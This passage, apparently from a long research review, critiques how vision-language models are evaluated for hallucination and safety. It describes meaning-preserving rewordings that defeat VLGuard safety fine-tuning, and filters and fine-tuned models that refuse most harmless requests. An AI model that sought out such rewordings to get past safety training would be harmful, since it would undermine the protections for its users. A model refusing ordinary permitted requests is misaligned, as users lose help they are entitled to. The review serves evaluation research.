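In the other main control, the team applied the same constant adjustment to every question, so the adjustment contained no information about any image. When the constant was a method's own average adjustment, it scored higher than the actual method for VCD and SID, and only 0.1 points lower for ICD. The best constant reached 86.9%, more than any of the three methods. The team chose it using the test questions, which favours it slightly, but did not tune the averages for accuracy.

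The case against SID is weaker than the case against VCD. Its AUC is well above chance, and it pushes correct answers 1.5 log-odds further than false ones, which is about half the typical margin. Bendre and colleagues dismiss the relationship as too weak to be useful because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the push. That is a harsh test when only 7% of the yes answers are false, because a rare group can explain little of the total variation even if it differs clearly. The result with a constant is stronger evidence against SID, because it means that any selectivity SID has did not help on POPE.

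Bendre and colleagues also tested captions, using 500 COCO photographs and three models. The table shows the share of captions with a hallucinated object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

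Greedy decoding was best throughout. The cut-off alone beat both VCD and SID, except for SID on LLaVA. Replacing VCD's adjustment on LLaVA with random noise of similar size lowered the rate from 57.2% to 51.4%. The same replacement left SID's rate almost unchanged.

They say the cut-off helps because it makes sampling behave like greedy decoding, but this is only partly true at the usual setting. On LLaVA, the overlap between sampled and greedy answers rose from 0.34 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence intervals overlap. The cut-off may help mainly by removing unlikely words, and under either explanation it would help without the contrast.

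Bendre and colleagues also found that, in the finished captions, all three methods had raised the logits of hallucinated objects more often than they had lowered them, on every model. Those captions are a biased sample, because a word is less likely to appear if a method lowers its logit. The team therefore repeated the analysis on the ten leading candidates at each step. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, the logits of real and hallucinated objects mostly moved in the same direction. The one clear exception was SID on LLaVA, which raised the logits of 59% of the real objects and lowered those of 61% of the hallucinated ones. The layer-by-layer analysis covers only one older model and only yes/no questions, so it doesn't show how the methods act inside newer models.

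### What remains of contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding may work better when the contrast input has no image than when it has a noised one. Shin tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with greedy decoding in every condition and 2,400 questions per set. On the set with co-occurring objects, removing the image from the contrast input raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.5%. It corrected 38 wrong answers and made 16 correct ones wrong, a difference that remains significant after correcting for testing three sets ($p=0.012$). False yes answers fell from 141 to 125 and missed objects from 253 to 247. A shift towards yes or no alone would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so this looks like a small real improvement. In the same program, contrast with a noised image raised false yes answers from 141 to 220.

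The improvement is limited. Both kinds of error also fell on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B with co-occurring objects, but on the newer LLaVA-NeXT, all 69 changed answers went from no to yes. In long captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the image raised the share of mentioned objects that were false from 25.7% to 28.2%.

In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that contrastive methods differ too much to be judged together. In their POPE tests, AvisC raised the rate of yes answers from 74.4% to 76.0% for objects that were present and lowered it from 8.1% to 7.0% for objects that were absent. Another method, SID, was slightly more accurate than AvisC (84.7% against 84.5%) but increased false yes answers to 8.9%, so ranking by accuracy would favour the method that hallucinates more. AvisC's result is stronger evidence if the baseline used greedy decoding. If the baseline sampled its answers,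 the cut-off alone could reduce both kinds of error, as it did in Yin and colleagues' COCO results.

To avoid such confusion, Chen and colleagues showed a model 2,000 photographs with five candidate objects each. They compared the logits before any cut-off to check whether the contrast favoured the real objects over the absent ones. Some methods consistently favoured the real objects, while others made strong corrections that also introduced more errors. Yin and colleagues' conclusion that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination is therefore probably too broad, although little evidence remains for VCD itself.

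Reports on newer methods often include some measure of yes answers, but the choice of measure matters. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) lists a "yes-ratio gap" next to accuracy. If this gap is the distance between the yes-rate and one half, it cannot reveal the problem with VCD. On the COCO questions, VCD reduced that distance from 10.8 points to 3.6 while it multiplied the false answers. Separate counts of false yes answers and missed objects would reveal this problem.

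A large gain can also start from a weak baseline. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* combines contrastive decoding with a trained hallucination detector and reports an improvement in $F_1$ of up to 23 points, or 33%. The original score must then have been about 70, close to the 66.7 that a model gets by always answering yes, so the gain may largely come from correcting a tendency to answer yes. In the method's favour, the paper reports particularly good answers about absent objects, and a detector trained on COCO also helped on the other image collections.

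### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE's answer key inherits mistakes from the COCO annotations. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people re-examined all 500 photographs and agreed on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous. Where the official answer was yes, 9.3% of the answers were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. In one photograph, the "motorcycle" was a scooter. Where the official answer was no, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, mostly because of small or partly hidden objects and unclear categories, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Overall, about 15% of the items are wrong or ambiguous, close to the 16% that Yan and colleagues judged invalid in their own sample.

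The lopsided errors favour models that often say yes. If a model correctly answers no whenever an object labelled "present" is actually absent, its official recall can be at most 90.7%. Five of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested exceed this, with InternVL2.5-26B-MPO reaching 95.9%, so they must have said yes to some objects that are not in the pictures. Models trained on COCO annotations might have learned the annotators' mistakes.

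Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored the models again. The table gives average $F_1$ scores over the three kinds of absent object, with each model's rank among the 17.

| Model | Yes-rate on POPE | POPE | RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 (7th) | 89.8 (16th) |
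| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9% | 87.9 (13th) | 92.8 (5th) |

The models that fell in the ranking answered yes more than half the time, while those that rose did so less often. Only 2.2 points separated first from thirteenth place on the original test, so moderate label errors could reorder the list.

Correcting the labels also changes how much hallucination the test detects. On questions about randomly chosen absent objects, the number of false yes answers roughly doubled for most models (for example, from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B), because the new count includes objects that the original labels wrongly listed as present. Some of the 130 extra objects that VCD appeared to recognise may also have been absent or doubtful.

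POPE is still easy for many models even with better labels. They answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding tests with more difficult absent objects.

### Shorter captions and lower CHAIR scores

A model can lower its CHAIR score by writing less. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) report this side effect of their training method. Attention heads control which parts of the input a model draws on. The researchers selected 32 heads whose attention to the image was lower around hallucinated words, and trained them to prefer human COCO captions to the model's own hallucinated ones. They also penalised object words when the heads' attention to the image was low.

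On 400 new COCO photographs, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were not in the photograph fell from 15.6% to 9.6%. But the average caption also shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. The human captions used in training were short, so the model had also learned to write short captions.

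A simple calculation shows how much brevity could matter. If every word carried the same independent risk of starting a hallucination, captions of 29.6 words would contain one in

$$1-(1-0.370)^{29.6/61.1}=20\%$$

of cases. Shortening alone could therefore explain the whole fall in the per-caption score. It could explain part of the fall in the per-object score too, because the original model hallucinates more as it goes on. That score was 10.7% when Sandhu and colleagues stopped the model after 64 tokens and 17.9% when they allowed 128.

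The results at different token limits allow a fairer comparison, between captions of similar length. The trained model averaged 43.7 words with a limit of 128 tokens, and the original averaged 49.5 with a limit of 64. At these lengths, 21.5% of the trained model's captions contained a hallucination, compared with 28.0% of the original's, and 9.2% of the objects it mentioned were false, compared with 10.7%. The relative improvement falls from 38% to 23% on the per-caption score and to 14% on the per-object score.

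As a separate control, Sandhu and colleagues trained randomly chosen heads in the same layers. This left the per-caption score on 200 photographs at its baseline of about 40%, whereas training the selected heads lowered it to 10%. The choice of heads clearly matters, but this control cannot show whether the score fell because the model used the image better or because it became more cautious.

Shorter captions explain less of the gain in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*. On LLaVA-1.5, the method reduced the per-caption score from 47.6% to 28.2%, while captions became only 11% shorter. Hallucinated objects per 100 tokens fell 48%, from 1.12 to 0.58. The share of real objects mentioned fell by about a tenth, from 80.6% to 72.0%, so the method removed a much larger share of false objects than of real ones. Padding captions with words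 that name no objects could also lower the per-token rate, but it would not change the per-object score, which fell from 13.3% to 7.3%.

Shorter captions do not always have lower scores. When Shin applied contrastive decoding against a removed image at every token, LLaVA's captions shrank from 83.6 to 69.8 words, yet the per-object score got worse. Style can also matter, even at a fixed length. Chen and colleagues had a model continue captions from a plain opening or from one with more adjectives but no additional objects. With continuations of equal length, the opening with more adjectives raised the per-caption score from 20.0% to 31.7%, while the per-object score barely changed. A method can therefore change a model's CHAIR score indirectly, by changing how the model describes things.

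### Rewording the questions and judging the answers

Yan and colleagues checked whether hallucination tests give stable results by running several of them on 20 versions of nine open models. They repeated each test with a different random seed, and again with reworded questions. They also had people check a sample of the responses for hallucinations. The table shows correlations between the models' scores, where 1 means perfect agreement.

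| Test | Format | Repeated | Reworded | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, caption part | Captions, scored with CHAIR | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions, open vocabulary | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | Open questions, rated by a model | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Open questions, rated by a model | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
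| HQH | Open questions, checked by a model | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

For POPE, the rewording made each question negative, which flipped the right answer. A model that uses the image and interprets the question correctly should do equally well on both versions. Otter, an early open model, answered yes to 76% of the original questions and 80% of the reversed ones, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 46%. Qwen-VL-7B instead answered yes to only 2% of the reversed questions, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 50%, which is chance level.

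Part of these drops may reflect trouble with negation instead of hallucination, and newer models probably handle negatives better. POPE's high agreement with human evaluation doesn't rule this out. The evaluators checked whether responses matched the images, so their agreement confirms that the scoring works but provides little evidence about why a model answered yes.

A trivial change in the prompt could drastically alter the length of captions. When the prompt changed from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", captions from one version of InstructBLIP went from 105 words to 10, and the share of false objects fell from 15.1% to 3.7%, with no change to the model. Even with the same prompt, one model may write a sentence and another a paragraph.

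The open-question tests were less sensitive to wording but depended on GPT-4o as a judge. MMHal-Bench scores correlate with human evaluation at 0.75, so the two share only about 56% of their variation ($0.75^2$). The judge's scores also varied between runs. On GAVIE, Otter was outside the top five in the first run and third in the second. Yan and colleagues think current models struggle to grade the severity of a hallucination consistently. A rating can also mix accuracy with other qualities, which is how MM-RLHF's MMHal-Bench rating rose while its hallucination rate stayed the same.

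Yan and colleagues designed a test, HQH, to narrow the judge's task. It has 4,000 open questions, and people removed those with wrong or unclear answers. The judge checks whether the main answer matches the reference, then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. The high correlations in the table come from the test's developers, but the new procedure may plausibly explain them, since checking a specific claim is easier than choosing a number on a scale.

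Counting the claims a model adds to its main answer can reverse a ranking. GLM-4V-9B's main answer was wrong for 32% of the questions, and Qwen-VL-7B's for 40%. But GLM-4V-9B often added explanations with false details. With those included, 42% of its responses contained a hallucination, compared with 40% for Qwen-VL-7B.

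## Safety gains from fine-tuning: leaked cues, rewording and over-refusal

Developers usually make a finished multimodal model safer by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Its attack success rate then tends to fall sharply. To check what these models learned, several teams have since removed cues from the test questions, reworded the questions or added harmless requests.

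### When the question gives away the picture

A multimodal safety test should check whether a model detects danger in an image, but often the question already describes the danger. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gambling scene paired with a question about an online gambling site. A model can refuse that question from the text alone.

To find out how common this is, they ran a safety classifier on four benchmarks, once with the image and question together and once with the question alone. The classifier flagged 54.8% of the pairs in SafeBench, and for nearly all of these (54.4% of the benchmark) it also flagged the question alone. The gap between these two figures was below one percentage point on all four benchmarks. A classifier that made little use of the images would produce the same result, so this is only suggestive.

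A training experiment is more convincing. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, sometimes with only text and sometimes with images and text. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers, PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO, which MM-RLHF also builds on. If the older benchmarks required a model to understand images, text-only training should do worse on them than training with images and text.

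The team also built a test without the leak, VLSBench, which has 2,241 pairs of images and questions. Language models wrote harmful questions about dangerous scenes, then GPT-4o rewrote them until the words alone were harmless. In one item, a picture of drugs and syringes comes with a question about getting fast results from "this equipment". GPT-4o also grades the answers, counting both refusals and answers with a suitable warning as safe. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

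| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.1 | 50.6 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| Text only, supervised | 95.8 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| Text only, DPO | 90.1 | 90.6 | 98.0 | 14.0 |
| Images and text, supervised | 81.9 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| Images and text, DPO | 97.1 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 27.0 |
| Images and text, PPO | 88.0 | 96.4 | 99.7 | 35.5 |

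On the three older benchmarks, supervised training on text alone averages 97.3%, within a point of the best multimodal method. On VLSBench, however, every multimodal method beats every text-only one. A developer who reported only the older benchmarks could claim near-perfect multimodal safety for a model whose safety training contained no images.

The advantage of multimodal training depends on the model. Supervised training with images raises Qwen2-VL-7B's score on VLSBench from 13.8% to 78.4%. Training on text alone raises it to 67.4%, which is more than four fifths of the gain. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, text-only training achieves half the gain. The difference may arise because Qwen2-VL already recognises more of what is in a picture, and so can apply caution learned from text. The methods used different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

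VLSBench's developers filtered out the safe image-text pairs, so a model that adds a warning to every answer would score 100%. Hu and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 6.6% to 44.5% on a 500-item subset just by adding a safety instruction to the prompt, which is more than any of the training methods achieved on the full set. Without safe pairs, we can't tell whether the instruction made the model check more carefully for danger or warn more about everything.

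Without the images, InternVL2.5-8B's safety rate on 200 items fell from 17.0% to 12.5%, but Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 16.0% to 29.5% as its refusals went from 1.0% to 19.5%. Qwen2-VL-7B may have refused because the questions were about missing pictures, and the grader would count those refusals as safe.

### Refusals that follow the wording

VLGuard is one of the most widely used datasets for safety fine-tuning, and it supplied much of MM-RLHF's safety data. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals by models fine-tuned on VLGuard depended heavily on surface features of how the prompt was worded.

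The cause was in the training data. Some features unrelated to a request's meaning appeared almost entirely in the examples that VLGuard paired with refusals, while others dominated the examples it paired with ordinary answers. A model can reduce its training loss by learning these associations without learning to recognise harm. VLGuard's test questions share the same phrasing patterns, so this shortcut works on them too.

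The fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a harmful answer to 0.23% of VLGuard's harmful requests in their original wording. After one rewording that kept the meaning but changed the misleading feature, the rate was 29% (25% in a later breakdown in the paper). Paraphrases that left the feature unchanged had little effect, which suggests that the change in the feature caused the increase, not rewording in general. When Chen and colleagues hid the feature from the model, the probability of refusal also changed in the expected direction.

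The same shortcut made the model refuse harmless requests. It refused 4.5% of VLGuard's harmless questions as written and 92% after one harmless rewording. The table compares it with the original model and with two versions trained by machine unlearning, a different method. In the table, a harmful request counts as answered if any of three rewordings produced a harmful answer, so the figures after rewording are higher than they would be for a single attempt. SPA-VL is another safety dataset.

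| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful requests answered | After rewording | Harmless requests refused | After rewording | Harmless SPA-VL requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuned on VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% | 68.7% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% | 16.6% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 18.1% |

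The over-refusal in the last column appears without any rewording. The fine-tuned model seems to over-refuse only slightly when tested on VLGuard's own harmless questions, but it refuses more than two thirds of harmless questions from another source. An in-distribution test can therefore hide over-refusal as well as exaggerate safety.

Some of the safety gain is real. The fine-tuned model answers 55% of harmful requests after rewording, compared with 90% for the original model. On SPA-VL's harmful requests, fine-tuning lowers the attack success rate from 46.4% to 14.3%.

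### Unlearning and what it leaves behind

Chen and colleagues' remedy avoids refusals as training targets. Machine unlearning tries to remove a model's ability to produce certain material. One of their methods, representation misdirection (RMU), takes the model's internal state $M_\theta(x)$ for a harmful example $x$ and pushes it towards a random vector $v$, scaled by a constant $\kappa$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{harmful}}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x)-\kappa v\rVert^2\right].$$

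The other, negative preference optimisation (NPO), resembles DPO with only the rejected half of each pair. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{harmful}}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(x)}\right)\right],$$

which moves the model away from its original behaviour on harmful inputs. A second loss on ordinary data protects the model's other abilities. Because neither method links a request to a standard refusal, the model has less reason to learn which phrasings go with refusing.

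Both versions hold up far better under rewording, and accuracy on four ordinary visual question tests falls by at most about two points. However, many of their safe answers are irrelevant to the request. When the RMU version receives harmful requests from VLGuard, 94.0% of its responses are irrelevant, 4.8% are refusals and 1.3% are harmful. The NPO version splits about evenly between irrelevant answers and refusals. An irrelevant answer does no harm, but it gives a user who asks about something dangerous no warning or explanation.

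The over-refusal figures count only refusals, so if the RMU model gave irrelevant answers to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, it would still appear not to over-refuse. The ordinary visual tests make a general breakdown unlikely, but they contain few such questions.

Chen and colleagues designed their rewording around the weakness of supervised fine-tuning, so the unlearned models had an advantage. A separate automated text attack succeeded on 2.3% of requests with RMU and 5.5% with VLGuard fine-tuning, a much smaller difference than the rewording produced. Neither test searched for wordings that defeat the unlearned models in particular.

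### A perfect score from refusing everything

The table compares three hypothetical models, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The first refuses every request, the second refuses 60% of requests at random, and the third partly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Attack success rate | Difference in refusals | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
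| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 60 | 60 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses selectively | 90 | 10 | 10% | 80 | 2.52 |

*Reimagining Safety Alignment with an Image* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) subtracts one of the two refusal rates from the other, which gives the fifth column. In its comparison, one existing defence made Qwen2-VL refuse almost anything. The resulting model is useless but ranks first by attack success rate, so a safety score alone would have rewarded it.

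The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, apply it to refusals. With $H$ as the share of harmful requests refused and $F$ as the share of harmless ones,

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

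The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The separation $d'$ is high when the model refuses mainly harmful requests, and the threshold $c$ is low when it refuses many harmful and harmless requests alike. Since $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%, the team adds 0.5 to each number of refusals and 1 to each number of requests. The model that refuses everything then has a $d'$ of 0 and a $c$ of −2.58.

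Zhang and colleagues tested 22 model settings on 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. The models included two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B released by VLGuard's developers, one trained with VLGuard's safety examples mixed in and one without them. The team sent every request once as text alone and once with a blank white image. The thresholds with the blank image follow from the reported shifts.

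| Version | Input | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without VLGuard | Text | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 | +0.25 |
| With VLGuard | Text | 87.2% | 56.8% | 0.96 | −0.65 |
| Without VLGuard | Text and blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 | +1.10 |
| With VLGuard | Text and blank image | 95.4% | 71.9% | 1.10 | −1.13 |

With a blank image attached, the version with VLGuard refuses 95% of harmful requests and the other refuses 29%. The two versions separate harmful from harmless requests equally well, but the one with VLGuard refuses far more of both. On a table of attack success rates, this would look like an enormous improvement.

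These requests never depend on the picture, so the result is little evidence of how well models recognise danger in images. The harmless requests were chosen because they sound risky, so models would wrongly refuse everyday requests less often. Still, the result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding on SPA-VL.

The blank image clearly changed the threshold for refusing in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. Where it clearly changed refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, both always rose or both fell. Xia and colleagues had found a more useful effect in another LLaVA model, which refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones when a blank image was present. None of the 22 settings clearly repeated that pattern. A developer who tests safety with text alone may see different results once users attach images.

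### Over-refusal on newer models

MOSSBench tests over-refusal with 300 harmless requests that a model might refuse because of their images or wording. *SafeGRPO* used it, along with three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, to compare safety training methods on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking.

| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | Average safety on jailbreak tests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 90.6 | 27.0% |
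| VLGuard | 96.9 | 98.3% |
| Think-in-Safety | 97.9 | 68.7% |
| SafeGRPO | 99.2 | 24.3% |

VLGuard fine-tuning raises safety by six points, but the resulting model refuses 295 of the 300 harmless requests. SafeGRPO improves safety more, without such a rise in refusals. It uses reinforcement learning to train the model to label the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe before acting. The model is rewarded for its behaviour only if the combined label is right and its action matches that label, so it gets no such reward for refusing a harmless request. Its refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 27.0% to 24.3%. That is a difference of eight requests and may be chance, but the result rules out a large increase.

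VLGuard raised refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 95% on the larger 8-billion-parameter version, according to figures quoted in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026). That paper trains models to refuse harmful requests to point at things in a picture. Its training raised refusals from 9.7% to 96.5% on one of its two training domains, but also raised refusals on MOSSBench from 15.3% to 24.7%. The paper correctly calls this second increase modest compared with earlier methods, but it still means refusing about 28 more of the benchmark's 300 harmless requests.

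All these methods had less encouraging results on *DailySafe*, a new test of everyday hazards by Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026). It contains 195 conversations in which a user with ordinary aims runs into a risk that depends on earlier events. In one, the user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to slice tomatoes on it. A blanket refusal or vague warning does not count as safe, and a separate score measures whether the answers help. The team includes developers of SafeGRPO, so they were partly testing their own method.

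| Model and training | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| With VLGuard | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| With SafeGRPO | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| With VLGuard | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| With SafeGRPO | 5.1% | 6.7% |

VLGuard lowered both scores on both models and left almost no helpful answers. SafeGRPO slightly helped one model and slightly hurt the other. Each difference is only a few conversations because the original models already failed nearly every case. A test this hard for them cannot measure small safety gains. The cases are solvable, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both scored above 92% on safety, but part of their lead may reflect general ability more than safety training.

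DailySafe avoids the leak that Hu and colleagues found. Removing the images lowered the safety score of all 16 models tested, by as much as 41 points. Replacing each image with a written description raised the score for 14 of them, which suggests that many failures occurred because the models overlooked something in the image.

### Neither refusing nor simply answering

Some requests have a better response than either refusal or plain compliance. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, asked 18 models to describe images that contained written instructions. When the instruction was harmful, the ideal response, which they call safe completion, was to describe the image, warn about the content and avoid repeating dangerous details.

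GPT-5 answered directly in 97.2% of harmful cases, and its safe completion rate was only 2.2%. GPT-4.1 refused in 70.4% of them, and its safe completion rate was only 0.2%. GPT-5-Nano had the highest rate, at 12.9%. On matching images with harmless instructions, 17 of the 18 models refused less than 2% of the time, so their refusals in harmful cases were a response to the content rather than the format.

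The refusal rates can mislead because the grading lets one answer count as both a refusal and a safe completion. The human baseline, for example, scores 100% on both. Most of the answers behind GPT-5-Nano's 14.5% refusal rate may therefore be good, while almost none of GPT-4.1's refusals are. The standard is also strict. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that reading out a harmful question is less dangerous than answering it, so a direct description is not necessarily a serious failure.

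### Filters that flag blank inputs

Many developers also use a second model as a filter, which labels each input as safe or unsafe before it reaches the main model. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as filters, eight of them built or fine-tuned for that role. Their benchmark has about 184,000 samples of text, images, audio and video.

One part of the benchmark masks harmful inputs by replacing text with a repeated placeholder, images with blank ones and sound with silence, keeping the length or size the same. Nothing harmful remains, so a filter should pass the input. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B still flagged 87% of masked inputs on average, and MultiGuard, a dedicated filter, flagged 77%. Several others flagged almost none.

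Another part pairs harmless images with harmless questions phrased like known attacks. The table shows both kinds of false alarm next to the share of VLSBench items that each filter caught.

| Filter | VLSBench items caught | Harmless images flagged, attack-like phrasing | Flagged after image masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 87% | 79% | 99% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 100% | 74% | 0% |
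| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91% | 37% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80% | 25% | 0% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 71% | 3% | 0% |

Among these five filters, the one with the perfect VLSBench score flags almost three quarters of the harmless images, while the one with the lowest score flags hardly any. GuardReasoner passes the masking test, so what it flags does depend on content, but phrasing alone is often enough to trigger a flag. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B fails both tests and also flags 93% of ordinary image questions from MME, although its average safety score is a respectable 80.3 out of 100.

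Fine-tuning produced a similar trade-off. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a filter, its safety score rose by 6 points on plain harmful requests and 21 on jailbreaks, but its score for avoiding the two kinds of false alarm fell by 12. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, the gains were 17 and 48 points and the loss was 31. Both models' scores on ordinary harmless inputs changed by a point or less, so a developer who checked for over-refusal only with such inputs would have missed the increase in false alarms.

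### SRPO: gains on five cross-modal tests

Safety training can do better when it targets the combination of image and text. In *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 4,779 image-text pairs whose parts are harmless alone but dangerous together. In one pair, the image shows bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner, and the text is a request to clean the bathroom following the instructions. A good answer warns the user that mixing the two products releases chlorine gas.

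Their method, Safety-aware Reasoning Path Optimization (SRPO), trains the model on the steps that lead to such a warning. For each example, the model imitates a reference chain of reasoning $\tau^*$. At each step $i$, it also samples different continuations until it has one chain $\tau_i^+$ that ends in the right answer and one, $\tau_i^-$, that does not. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i\log p_\theta(v_i\mid v_{i-1})+\lambda\sum_i\left[-k\log\sigma\big(\log p_\theta(\tau_i^+)-\log p_\theta(\tau_i^-)\big)\right],$$

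where the $v_i$ are the steps of the reference chain, $k$ scales the comparison and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The comparison teaches the model at which step the reasoning went wrong, whereas ordinary DPO compares only whole answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | After | LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USBBench, attack success (lower is better) | 75.3 | 42.4 | 78.9 | 50.4 |
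| SafeBench, attack success (lower is better) | 32.2 | 7.5 | 29.4 | 7.2 |
| MLLMGuard, detection of safety problems | 38.2 | 65.3 | 26.5 | 50.2 |
| MSSBench, accuracy | 55.4 | 73.9 | 56.4 | 71.2 |
| VLSBench, safe answers | 20.5 | 67.4 | 18.6 | 50.7 |

(This SafeBench is not the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment.) Both models improve on all five benchmarks, by far more than sampling error is likely to explain. Other teams built these benchmarks, and Cai and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using a sixth benchmark of their own, not these scores. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL on their dataset with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a related method, and SRPO did better than all three on every benchmark. Some of the training images and some of VLSBench's images came from COCO, so the two sets may share photographs.

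MSSBench provides the best evidence that the models have not just learned to refuse. Half of its pairs are safe and half are unsafe, so a model that refuses everything scores about 50%. Both models started near that level and rose above 70%. On USBBench, a second measure, ARR, also improves, from 4.7 to 2.8 for Qwen2.5-VL. Cai and colleagues do not define ARR, but if it is the refusal rate on harmless requests, SRPO reduced both successful attacks and over-refusal. Testing the models on MOSSBench would measure over-refusal more directly.

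The VLSBench result looks less remarkable next to Hu and colleagues' figures. Qwen2.5-VL scores 67.4% with SRPO. The older Qwen2-VL got the same score after supervised training on text alone, and scored 11 points higher after training with images. The base models and perhaps the grading differ, so this does not show that SRPO is worse, but it does mean that a model can score 67% on VLSBench without any multimodal safety training.

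SRPO's main experiments do not test the models on reworded questions. A group of language model agents wrote the training questions and people then revised them, so the questions could share patterns of phrasing. Only a test with reworded questions would show whether the models rely on those patterns. The experiments also do not measure general visual ability, so it is unknown whether the training weakens other skills.

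The claim that the trained models surpass most commercial ones depends on which paper's scores are used. Cai and colleagues list GPT-4o at 69.5% on VLSBench, but Hu and colleagues measured 21.4%. SRPO beats GPT-4o by 46 points if the lower figure is used, but trails it by two if the higher one is. The two papers' scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro are within half a point of each other, so a general difference in grading probably doesn't explain the gap. GPT-4o may have changed between the two tests.

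## Visual benchmarks answered without the images

Models can answer many questions in tests of general visual ability from the text alone, just as the wording of many safety questions reveals the danger. A higher score on such a test may therefore come from a better language model rather than better vision. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), a Stanford University study, reported that some of the leading models of the time kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images.

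### Descriptions of missing pictures

The team first asked 200 questions about pictures it had not attached, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates. It counted an answer as a "mirage" if GPT-5 judged that it described the missing picture without any sign of doubt. The tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude gave such answers more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured similar rates, from 57% to 75%, in 14 models.

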